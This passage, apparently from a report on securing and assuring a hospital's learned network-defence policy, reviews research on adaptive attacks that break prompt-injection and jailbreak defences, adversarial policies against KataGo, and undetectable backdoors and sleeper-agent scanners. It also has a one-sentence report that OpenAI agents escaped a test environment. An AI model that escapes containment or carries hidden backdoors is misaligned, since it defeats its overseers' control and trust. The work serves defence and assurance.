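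Regular updates limit how long a successful attack stays useful, and they may make some of what the intruder has learned useless, but they make a first success less likely only if the new versions are harder to beat. If the vendor replaces the policy every 90 days, an intruder on the live network gets 900 attempts at each version and has an 8.6% chance of beating it at least once. But if every new version also fails once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20,000 attempts is still 86%.

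### Experiments with fixed victims

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019) tested this kind of attack on simulated robots. The victims were policies that another group had already trained and published for two-player contests, such as a penalty shootout. The victim's weights stayed fixed while an adversary learned by playing against it. A fixed victim is, in effect, part of the adversary's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to find its weaknesses. In a game where one robot tries to run past another, the adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It never stood up, and won by moving in ways that disrupted the victim's behavior.

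In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing at the wrong moment and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search (looking ahead before each move). The researchers added a rule that blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which found an unrelated weakness: it let KataGo form a ring of stones, then captured them. The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search.

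More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not stop the attack. The second adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo plays much better than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72%.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes two attacks on the retrained program. In the first, the researchers further trained an earlier adversary against the December 2023 version, and it won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this adversary and another one to the training. The researchers then trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when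 KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. These rates are lower than those against the original program, so the extra training made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness.

A policy can therefore beat almost every opponent and still lose to one trained specifically against it. KataGo's history also shows that a vendor can't assume retraining on a known attack has fixed the problem. Someone has to attack the new version too, preferably starting from the old attacker. The Go adversaries could play against an exact copy of the program under exactly known rules, an advantage most hospital intruders would lack.

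### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers from a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks broke all 12 defences fully or substantially, with success rates above 90% for most.

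The original tests usually used a fixed list of known attacks, or a general attack program not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used attackers that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Some used reinforcement learning, some used automated search, and some were people, including more than 500 in an online competition. Against two defences that rely on carefully worded prompts, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also defeated three other defences that had trained the model on examples of attacks.

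This is strong evidence that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is a poor predictor of how well an attacker who adapts would do. It is weaker evidence about how much effort a real attack would take, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail. They also kept each defence's original tests, so the success rates don't show which defence is best.

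### Resisting the training attacker and resisting a new one

A defender's record against the attacker that trained it can mislead in the same way. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more successful training attacker doesn't always produce a better defender. The researchers ran two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small language model on 560 training tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then trained one defender on each attacker's successful attacks and tested both defenders on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The strongest of these succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the defender trained on PISmith's attacks, and on 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

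The likely reason is that PISmith kept finding the same few strategies in different words. He and colleagues therefore built an attacker that earns extra reward for new strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and the program keeps a catalogue of the strategies found so far. A second score, ES, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully the catalogue explains a new attack. The extra reward for a successful attack is

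$$r = 1 - \text{ES}$$

so a success that merely repeats a known strategy might earn 0.1 and a novel one 0.8. With the same method of training the defender, attacks from this program brought the worst result on the 40 tasks down to 20.0%. The sets of attacks also differed in size, and nobody has checked the ES scores against human judgement, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

The full PIPETTE method also changes how the defender learns. He and colleagues compared the finished defenders with existing ones, first against prewritten attacks and then against a search that could revise its attack up to 248 times per task.

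| Model | Defence | Success of prewritten attacks | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.81% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.52% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.24% | 10.0% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, the two defences looked the same against prewritten attacks, but the adaptive search beat one six times as often as the other.

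Part of the difference between the columns arises because the search makes many attempts at each task. But if each attempt against SecOPD had an independent 0.52% chance of success, 248 attempts would succeed on about 73% of tasks, far more than the observed 30%. The chance of success evidently varies widely between tasks, with almost every attack failing on some. The 86% calculated earlier for the hospital could be too high for the same reason, or too low because a real intruder learns from failures.

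PIPETTE's results are promising but limited. The 10% figure represents four of 40 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 24%. The search used a small model to write its attacks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that attacks might succeed more often with a larger budget. GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against GPT-Red, its training attacker, but that result can't replace a test with a new adaptive attacker.

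### From an emulated network to a real one

Differences between the training network and the real one can also make a defender look better than it is. *FOE-Dreamer* reduces this problem by training its defender on an emulated network, in which eight machines run real software while scripts simulate the users and the attackers. The defender checks the network every five seconds and can, for example, isolate a machine, restart it or set up a decoy. Training took three days on eight parallel copies of the network, which allowed at most about 4,100 episodes of 100 steps each.

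The two scripted attackers were a cautious one, which withdrew from a machine as soon as something looked like a decoy, and an opportunistic one, which often carried on. The table shows each defender's average score. Penalties make the scores negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Best other learned defender | −102 | −76 |
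| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| No defence | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer clearly did best, but the researchers tested it only against the two scripted attackers it had trained against, and their threat model excluded attackers that learn from the defender's behaviour. The results therefore show that the defender learned its training problem well. An intruder who notices when the defender sets up decoys, and waits, might do much better than either script.

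The researchers call their test environment an "operational network", but it had no real users or intruders, and they leave the move to a production network for future work. *FOE-Dreamer* cites an earlier experiment in which policies trained in a simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on an emulator built to match it. Moving from an emulator to a hospital could lower the success rate further, by an unknown amount.

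Emulation revealed problems that a simpler simulator might have missed. Sudden bursts of user activity temporarily disrupted part of the defender's model. When an attacker altered a scheduled script, no alert appeared until the script next ran, so no policy could have reacted sooner.

The hospital vendor trained its policy in a simulator, so before release it should measure how differently the policy performs on real machines. Suppose it runs the same 200 attacks in the simulator and on 20 spare machines with real software, and the policy stops 188 in the simulator (94%) but 150 on the machines (75%). The vendor should then report the 75% and state that even this figure comes from a test network.

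### How a frozen policy goes out of date

A policy that works well at first can become less suitable as conditions change. Engineers call this drift. Sometimes the inputs change, as when a new scheduling system doubles the normal number of logins. The right action can also change while the inputs look the same. For example, if a ward starts keeping its drug charts on a formerly spare workstation, isolating that machine becomes much more harmful, but nothing in the alerts shows the change.

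The vendor can measure changes in the inputs with the population stability index, a statistic that banks use to check whether their credit models still fit their customers:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here q is the share of cases in each category when the vendor tested the policy, and p is the share now. Suppose the encoder's severity ratings have changed like this:

| Severity | At testing | Now | Contribution |
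|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 15% | 22% | 0.027 |
| Critical | 5% | 13% | 0.076 |

The index is about 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. But the vendor can't learn from the index why the ratings changed. There may be more attacks, a new monitoring tool may produce more alerts, or an intruder may be flooding the system. The index also doesn't measure whether the policy still chooses well, so a high value is a reason to test the policy but isn't enough by itself to justify retraining it.

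### Freezing or continual learning

The best argument for letting the policy learn in use is that it could respond to such changes within days, using data from the real network instead of a simulator, and could adapt to each hospital separately. It would also be harder to practise against, because an attack that worked last week might fail this week. A frozen policy keeps making the same mistake until somebody notices it and ships a replacement.

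The best argument against continual learning is that an intruder can supply some of the lessons. Suppose the policy keeps an estimate, Q, of how useful it is to isolate a machine after a certain kind of printer alert, and isolates the machine whenever Q is above zero. After each case it updates the estimate:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.05\,(r - Q)$$

where r is the reward for that case. Q starts at 0.6. An intruder repeatedly triggers the alert with harmless activity, so every isolation turns out to be unnecessary and earns a reward of −1. After ten such cases Q falls below zero, and the policy stops isolating machines for this kind of alert. The intruder can then attack through a printer.

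The vendor could lower the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005, and the intruder would then need 94 cases. But the policy would also take about ten times as long to adapt to genuine changes, and the vendor let it learn so that it could adapt to them. Screening the data helps only if the vendor can tell staged activity from ordinary activity, and a policy that could do this reliably would not have been misled by the staged activity.

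Testing becomes harder too, because if the policy changes every night and a full set of tests takes two days, the version in use is never fully tested. New training can also overwrite what the policy learned earlier, so a policy that has adapted to this month's phishing attacks may handle last year's ransomware worse. The policy also affects the data it learns from, because once it has isolated a machine, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had waited.

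For the hospital, freezing seems the better choice, because intruders can influence its data and a wrong isolation can interrupt care. Continual learning makes more sense where mistakes do little harm, feedback is reliable and nobody gains from corrupting it, as in a system that adjusts server-room cooling. The case for freezing also depends on how quickly the vendor can replace the policy, and is much weaker if a replacement takes two years.

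### Certified changes around a frozen model

Some researchers want a system to keep improving while a statistical test checks each change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent for fixing software bugs whose underlying language model stays frozen. The agent can change which strategy instructions it adds to its prompt and parts of its harness, such as its step limit. This agent would not count as frozen under the checklist for the hospital's policy.

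Each proposed change has to pass a test. If an agent tested 100 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would almost certainly pass (99.4%). The design therefore sets a total error budget, δ₀, and spends a shrinking share of it on each successive change:

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{3.39\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}$$

With a total budget of 5%, the first change gets 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.026%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many changes there are, but later changes need much stronger evidence. "Anytime-valid" means the test stays reliable even if the agent checks the results repeatedly and stops at any point.

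For changes to the harness, the agent runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the improvement. It then subtracts a correction, because a new version may change the situations that the agent meets:

$$\text{corrected gain} = \text{lower estimate} - \varepsilon W$$

W measures how far apart the two versions' scores are, and ε is how strongly a change in the agent is expected to change its situation. The agent accepts the change if the corrected gain is no worse than a small permitted loss. Suppose the lower estimate is +0.03, W is 0.10 and the permitted loss is 0.01. If ε is 0.2, the corrected gain is +0.01 and the agent accepts. If ε is 0.5, it is −0.02 and the agent refuses. The operator has to choose ε in advance, and Sengupta acknowledges that it can't be estimated during operation with a guarantee of its own.

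The certificate records the decision, the error budget used and the relevant measurements. At best it shows that, under these assumptions, a change probably did not make average performance much worse. Sengupta takes the statistical parts from published results but describes their combination, in an agent that generates its own data, as an open conjecture. This limit is important because an operator would rely on the combination.

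The experiments don't settle the matter. On 52 bug-fixing tasks, one model solved 29 with every algorithm switched off and 34 with the full set. It solved 36 with only the test for harness changes switched on, but that test had accepted no changes, so the agent was effectively the same one that had solved 29. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference of seven tasks, more than the five-task gain for the full set. Sengupta left this test out of the full set because it took about 90 minutes a round, while everything else together took about seven minutes.

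A further problem for the hospital is that the certificate covers average performance on the agent's own tasks, but an intruder looks for the worst case and may influence which tasks the agent sees. A vendor could still use the shrinking error budget to decide whether a retrained policy is better than the old one, as long as it also tests the new policy against attacks.

### Retraining offline on a schedule

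The vendor can get most of the benefit of learning while keeping the deployed policy frozen. It retrains a separate copy and releases the result as a new version:

1. Collect data from the hospital and hold it for 60 days, so that staff can remove records from any intrusion they discover in the meantime.
2. Retrain the copy in the confined training environment, against several attackers.
3. Freeze the new policy and train fresh attackers against it.
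4. Run regression tests, which check that the new policy still handles what the old one could.
5. Release it in stages.
6. Keep the old version ready, and return to it if the results cross a limit set beforehand.

A failed attack in the third step may only mean that the attacker was weak. A new attacker may succeed too rarely to learn anything once the defender has improved, as He and colleagues warn. At least one attacker should therefore start from the previous attacker's weights, as the later Go adversaries did. Another should start from scratch, because an attacker that starts from old weights may keep looking for old weaknesses.

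In the fourth step, the vendor should compare the two policies case by case. Suppose the old policy fails 140 of 2,000 stored scenarios and the new one fails 105. The totals don't show that the new policy fixed 60 failures and introduced 25. Someone should look at all 25, and the vendor might reject the policy if even one involves the patient-records server.

In the staged release, the new policy first runs in shadow, where it can recommend actions but not carry them out. It then controls 30 workstations for two weeks, then 150, then the whole network. The small stages can reveal only large problems. If the old policy wrongly isolates one machine per 1,000 machine-days, it would average 0.42 wrong isolations on 30 workstations over 14 days. A new policy five times worse would average 2.1, and the hospital would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one. A policy only twice as bad would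 probably go unnoticed at this stage.

Going back to the old version also brings back its known weaknesses, and the vendor must restore that version's encoder and settings too. If the vendor made the update to close a weakness that intruders are already using, a partial fix may be safer than going back.

### How US and EU rules treat planned changes

Regulators have begun to allow for this kind of updating. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device usually has to submit the device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since the end of 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the agency review a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission if it follows the plan.

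The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts for such a plan:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, performance tests and the way updates reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls those risks

The device must keep its intended use. The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, so models don't have to be frozen, but the manufacturer must decide beforehand what may change and how well the updated model must perform.

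The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

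The second rule doesn't clearly fit a frozen policy that the vendor replaces every few months, because such a policy doesn't learn in use. But planned retraining would probably fall outside the definition anyway if the provider described it in the first assessment. The Act's other requirements still apply to a planned change. Providers of high-risk systems must protect them against data poisoning where appropriate, and limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning.

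Neither set of rules is likely to apply directly to the hospital's policy. A tool that only defends a network is probably not a medical device, and under a recital of the AI Act, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. This could change if the vendor built the policy into a medical device.

The FDA's format is still a useful model for a contract. The hospital could let the vendor retrain the weights each quarter, keeping the same inputs and 1,801 actions, if the new version passes the agreed tests. Adding an action that shuts down a medical-device controller would need a new agreement. Because intruders won't wait for the quarterly update, the contract also needs an emergency procedure.

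### Triggers for an update in the hospital

The vendor and hospital should agree on measurable triggers before release, while nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad result. In this invented plan, most triggers lead to a new test, and only some lead directly to retraining.

| Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly test with newly trained attackers | Success in 16 of 200 scenarios (8 at release) | Retrain |
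| Isolations that analysts reverse each month | 18 of 250 (normally about 10) | Find the cause and retest |
| Stability index of the alert fields | Above 0.1 | Retest |
| Stability index of the alert fields | Above 0.25 | Retest, and have analysts approve isolations of critical machines meanwhile |
| Machines added or replaced since the last full test | 30 of 600 | Update the simulator and retest |
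| Newly reported attack method, tried in simulation | Success in 3 of 50 scenarios | Retrain with this method included |
| Copies of the policy found outside approved servers | One | Replace the policy |
| Time since the last full test | Six months | Retest |

The limits for the first two rows allow for chance. If the true success rate were still 4%, new attackers would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least 16 times in 200. If analysts still reversed 4% of isolations, the chance of 18 or more reversals in a month would be about 1%. But if the reversal rate doubled to 8%, the hospital would have only about a 70% chance of noticing in any one month. With a lower limit, it would notice sooner but have more false alarms.

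The vendor should replace a stolen policy because the intruder can now practise against it in private, in minutes instead of years. But a new version helps only if attacks on the old one no longer work. The vendor can check this by training an attacker against the stolen version and replaying 100 of its successful attacks on the replacement. If 70 still succeed, the replacement has barely improved the hospital's security, and the vendor should retrain with those attacks included before shipping a replacement.

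Suppose the stability index reaches 0.16 in March, after the hospital installs its new scheduling system. The vendor retests the policy against new attackers, which succeed in 9 of 200 scenarios, and keeps the policy. In August, new attackers succeed in 19, so the vendor retrains. The network hardly changed between the two tests, but the August attackers had found a better method, and a check on the inputs alone would have missed it.

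An intruder can also set off some of these triggers on purpose, for example by flooding the network with unusual alerts, hoping the vendor will retrain on them. A change in the inputs should therefore lead only to a test of the policy. If the policy passes, the vendor leaves it unchanged and the hospital investigates where the alerts came from.

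## How strong the evidence for separation is

The vendor now has inventories, hashes and test results to support its three claims, and a reviewer has to decide how strong each piece of evidence is. A search of the installed files is stronger evidence that the product contains no attacker than a signed statement is, because the search could have revealed an attacker if one were present.

### Grading the evidence

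A reviewer can judge how strong a piece of evidence is by asking how it would differ if the claim were false. A vendor's signed statement that no attacker remains is weak evidence, because a vendor that had forgotten about an old one would sign the same statement.

Suppose one in ten products like the hospital's contains leftover attack material, and every vendor signs a statement that its product is clean. After reading the statement, the reviewer should still put the chance of leftovers at 10%. Now suppose an inspection catches 90% of the products that contain leftovers and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

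$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%$$

For a claim that something is absent, the usual kinds of evidence rank as follows, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | Someone takes responsibility for the claim | The developer may be mistaken, or may mean something narrower |
| Design document | An account of how the separation should work | The product may not match the design |
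| Tests | The product behaved as claimed in the cases tried | It may behave differently in other cases |
| Inspection of the release | The files examined contain no recognisable attacker | The inspector may have missed a file, or a skill hidden in the weights |
| Structural proof | No permitted path connects two components | The map of paths may be incomplete, or the software that enforces it may have a fault |

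How the types of evidence rank depends on the claim. If the vendor says that the defender stops 95% of attacks, tests are the only direct evidence, and inspecting the files is almost no help.

Any of these kinds of evidence is stronger if a second person repeats the check independently, provided that they could catch what the first person missed. If the two inspectors' mistakes are unrelated, a second inspection as good as the first would lower the chance of leftovers from 1.1% to about 0.1%. But if both use a tool that skips compressed files, they will both miss an attacker in a compressed file. Repeating a check also doesn't turn it into a different kind of evidence, so an outsider's agreement with the design document can't substitute for inspecting the product.

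A structural proof is possible when the number of paths is limited. Suppose the hospital system has nine services and 14 permitted connections between them. A short program starts at the explainer and follows every connection in the direction that data can flow. It reaches only the analyst's screen and the audit log, neither of which can send data to another service. This covers every permitted route from the explainer, which no number of trial runs could do. But the proof applies only to the list of 14 connections, so the reviewer still has to compare that list with the firewall rules and file permissions on the live machines, and look separately for routes through people, such as pasted tickets.

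### The rule of three

Tests give weak support to absence claims even when every test passes. Suppose the vendor runs the finished product for 3,000 sessions of ten minutes each and sees no attacker activity. If each session has the same independent chance p of showing some, the chance that n sessions in a row show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

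$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 clean sessions give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1% per session. If 700 hospitals use the product around the clock, they run about 100,000 sessions a day, so the test results are compatible with up to 100 sessions a day that involve attacker activity. The true number may well be zero, but the vendor would need 300,000 clean sessions to lower the bound to one a day.

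The bound also depends on how the vendor ran the test. If the vendor got the 3,000 sessions by replaying 30 scenarios 100 times each, with identical results, n is closer to 30 and the bound is 10%. If the monitoring would detect only half of attacker activity, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

More seriously, the bound covers only sessions like those in the test. Suppose part of the product misbehaves when a file name contains a certain eight-letter string, which appears in one ordinary session in a million. The 3,000 test sessions would have about a 0.3% chance of including it. The 0.1% bound would still be correct for ordinary use, where the true rate is far lower. But an intruder who knows the string could trigger the misbehavior every time.

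More testing is not a practical remedy, because there are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than six years. An intruder who doesn't know the string can use a cleverer search than trying every one, as the Go adversaries did when they found KataGo's weaknesses. The vendor should therefore quote the rule of three only for accidental faults in ordinary use, and report separately what happened when someone tried to make the product fail.

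### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can sometimes plant one that the customer has no practical way to detect. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model to approve loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants a way to guarantee approval by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount they request.

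The two main methods rely on different assumptions. One works on any classifier and uses a digital signature. The trainer keeps a private key and adds a check to the model. If a small part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, so a tester can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who examines the weights may be able to find the added check.

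The other method hides the backdoor even from someone who examines the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers so that they conceal a pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden this way in random Fourier features, a simple method that passes the input through fixed random functions and learns only how to combine the results. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors can't be solved efficiently. They describe a similar backdoor for random networks with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of a different problem.

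These are strong results, but neither proof of the second kind covers a network with several learned layers or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The hospital therefore can't tell from these proofs whether its policy could contain a backdoor that survives full inspection. Both methods also require a trainer who intends to deceive. A vendor that leaves an attacker in the product by mistake won't have disguised it with cryptography, so an inspection that finds no attacker is still good evidence that none was left in by mistake.

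If the hospital doesn't trust the vendor, it can't rule out a backdoor by examining the finished policy. Hashes and signatures would confirm that the policy is the approved one, even if it contains a backdoor. The hospital would need evidence about the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers and verify that the trainer used them correctly. The hospital could pick the random seed after the vendor has fixed its code and data, then pay an outsider to repeat the training and compare the results. Training the attacker cost the vendor about $28,000, so this check might be affordable for a policy of similar size, though an exact comparison needs software that gives the same result every time.

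Remedies that take less work are less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor planted with the signature method can be made to survive a little further training by the customer. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the customer knows how large a change the trigger makes, but a trainer who knows what noise to expect can design the trigger to withstand it.

Backdoors planted only through training data are easier to recover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can convey a trigger rule to the model only through the labels on training examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four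 language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

This result is of limited help to the hospital because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a hospital that suspects nothing has none. The result also doesn't apply to either 2022 method, which put the secret directly into the weights or the random numbers.

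### Scanning a language model for hidden behaviour

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes earlier Anthropic research which found that language models can keep a hidden behaviour through later safety training. The hospital's encoder is a language model that the vendor may have bought, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for a backdoor scan.

Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's attention and how predictable they make its output. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoored behaviour. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports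 few false alarms.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. That fits the encoder fairly well, since an intruder would probably want a trigger that always produces "severity: low". But the scanner needs the model's files, so the vendor couldn't use it on a hosted model. Microsoft also warns that the scanner can miss some kinds of backdoor.

Other detectors have similar limits. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 85% recall and no false positives, but only on one model that was already known to have a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, on a similar model, ranked phrases about being deployed as the most likely triggers. Those phrases were close in meaning to the real trigger, but none of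 them set off the backdoor. A result like that gives a reviewer somewhere to look. A scan that finds nothing belongs with the tests in the ranking above, because it shows only that one search method did not find a backdoor.

### OpenAI's statement about GPT-Red

OpenAI writes in its post on its attack model, "We keep GPT‑Red separate from the models we deploy." This could mean several things, and the published evidence differs for each.

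| Possible meaning | Published support | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red and the deployed models have different weights | Description of the training in the technical paper | Hash and training history of every deployed model |
| No OpenAI product can call GPT-Red | The statement itself | Server settings, and failed attempts to load GPT-Red from a production account |
| Outsiders can't obtain GPT-Red | The statement itself | A list of the people and services with access, the storage controls and the access logs |
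| Deployed models have not learned GPT-Red's skill | None | A test for residual attack skill on GPT-5.6 and a suitable control |

The first meaning has the best support. OpenAI's technical paper describes how GPT-Red was developed from GPT-5.5, but it is a design document, not an inspection. It shows that the attacker came from a production model, but doesn't rule out that a production model also came from the attacker. An outsider would want confirmation that OpenAI has never built a deployed model by further training GPT-Red or merging its weights into another model.

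It would be hard to check any of this by using OpenAI's products. The company mixed ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training to preserve skills such as following instructions and working with code. GPT-Red therefore probably answers everyday requests much as other GPT models do, and a customer who received its answers by mistake might not notice.

The published material doesn't describe how OpenAI enforces or checks the separation. The technical paper lists use by OpenAI's employees in many different settings as a goal for the attacker. That is sensible for a testing tool, but each additional setting may need access to the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red is not a product and will not be released, but this adds little evidence because the report relays the company's position and doesn't describe an independent check.

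The statement is probably true in its ordinary sense, since OpenAI has strong commercial and security reasons to keep such a model to itself. But a company can sincerely make a false statement about its own systems, as OpenAI did about the test environment that its agents escaped in July. The evidence for GPT-Red's separation is a design document for the weights and OpenAI's statement for everything else.

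OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish its storage controls and access lists, since they would help a thief. It could instead show them to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor could publish what they examined and concluded. Without that risk, OpenAI could also improve the sentence by defining "separate" and "deploy", and especially by saying whether models used only by its own staff count as deployed.

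### A short assurance case for the hospital

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the assumptions it needs. In this invented example, the hospital vendor claims that release 4.2 contains no trained attacker, that its policy doesn't learn in use, and that its language model can affect the policy's choices only through the encoder's 48 possible outputs. The vendor divides this overall claim into five smaller ones.

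| Claim | Evidence | Main kind of evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release contains no attacker files | Inventory of the package, and 40 failed attempts to start an attacker | Inspection | The hospital installed the package that the vendor inspected |
| The encoder has no unusual attack skill | Comparison with its base model after fine-tuning | Tests | Fifty steps of fine-tuning would reveal the skill |
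| The policy's weights don't change | Read-only files, a hash in every log entry and a monthly replay | Inspection and tests | Nobody with administrator access alters the logs |
| The encoder can send only 48 different outputs | Code that rejects anything else, and a trial of all 48 | Structural proof | The policy accepts alert data from no other source |
| The explainer can't send data to the policy | Map of connections, and replay with the explainer off | Structural proof | The map matches the live system |

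The case deliberately excludes the claims that the policy stops most attacks and that explanations help analysts, because those need different evidence. It also doesn't cover a dishonest vendor. If the hospital wants protection against one, the vendor has to add a claim about the training and support it with evidence such as an independent rerun.

The reviewer begins with the assumptions because nobody has tested them. The reviewer compares the package hash in the inventory with the hash of the package on the hospital's server, and they don't match. The vendor made the inventory on 3 March, then corrected a display error and shipped a new package on 5 March under the same version number. The inventory may describe the earlier package accurately, but it fails the review because the hospital isn't using that package.

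*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, calls this kind of problem configuration drift. An auditor examines one configuration and treats the result as evidence about another, even though a small-looking change between the two may have altered the risk.

The vendor repeats the inventory on the installed package and finds a folder of 40 recorded attacks. An engineer had used them to reproduce the display error and forgotten to delete them. The vendor removes the folder and issues release 4.2.1. Because the package has changed again, the vendor repeats the inventory, the attempts to start an attacker, the replay and the check of the connections. It does not need to repeat the comparison of the encoder with its base model, because the encoder's hash has not changed.

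To keep this from happening again, the vendor changes the build system so that it can't publish a package without an inventory for the same hash. The claims now refer to that hash instead of a version number.

The reviewer then looks for assumptions that several claims share. Here, most of the evidence depends on the vendor's build server. An intruder who controlled the server could add an attacker to the package and delete its entry from the inventory, and could also sign an altered policy as the approved one. The vendor can reduce this risk by having two teams build the package on separate machines and compare the hashes.

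Confidence in the whole case is also lower than confidence in each of its parts. If the reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five claims and errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A shared weakness such as the build server makes this calculation unreliable, so the reviewer should examine that weakness directly. A single overall grade would hide this, so the vendor should report a grade for each claim.

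### Who can check the case

The hospital's security staff can compare hashes, run the replay and check the connections on their own machines, but they can't see how the vendor trained the policy or where it keeps the attacker. The vendor's engineers can see all of this, but they want the product to pass. An outside security firm is the best choice to check the parts that matter most, provided the vendor gives it enough access and can't withhold payment over bad results.

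How much access is enough depends on what the auditor has to rule out. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance:

1. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and largely accept what the company tells them about the rest.
2. Over several months, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and check that the models they examine are the ones in use.
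3. Over several years, they have full access to the company's models and can investigate any part of the company.
4. At the highest level, they monitor the company continuously and assume that it may be trying to deceive them.

An audit at the second level could test whether GPT-Red's weights differ from those of the deployed models it examines. It could still miss a system that the company didn't disclose, so the broader claim that no product can reach GPT-Red needs an audit closer to the third level. The proposal loosely estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the top two. Auditing the hospital's much smaller case would cost $24,000 if an outside reviewer charged $2,000 a day and needed 12 days to repeat the inventory and the main tests.

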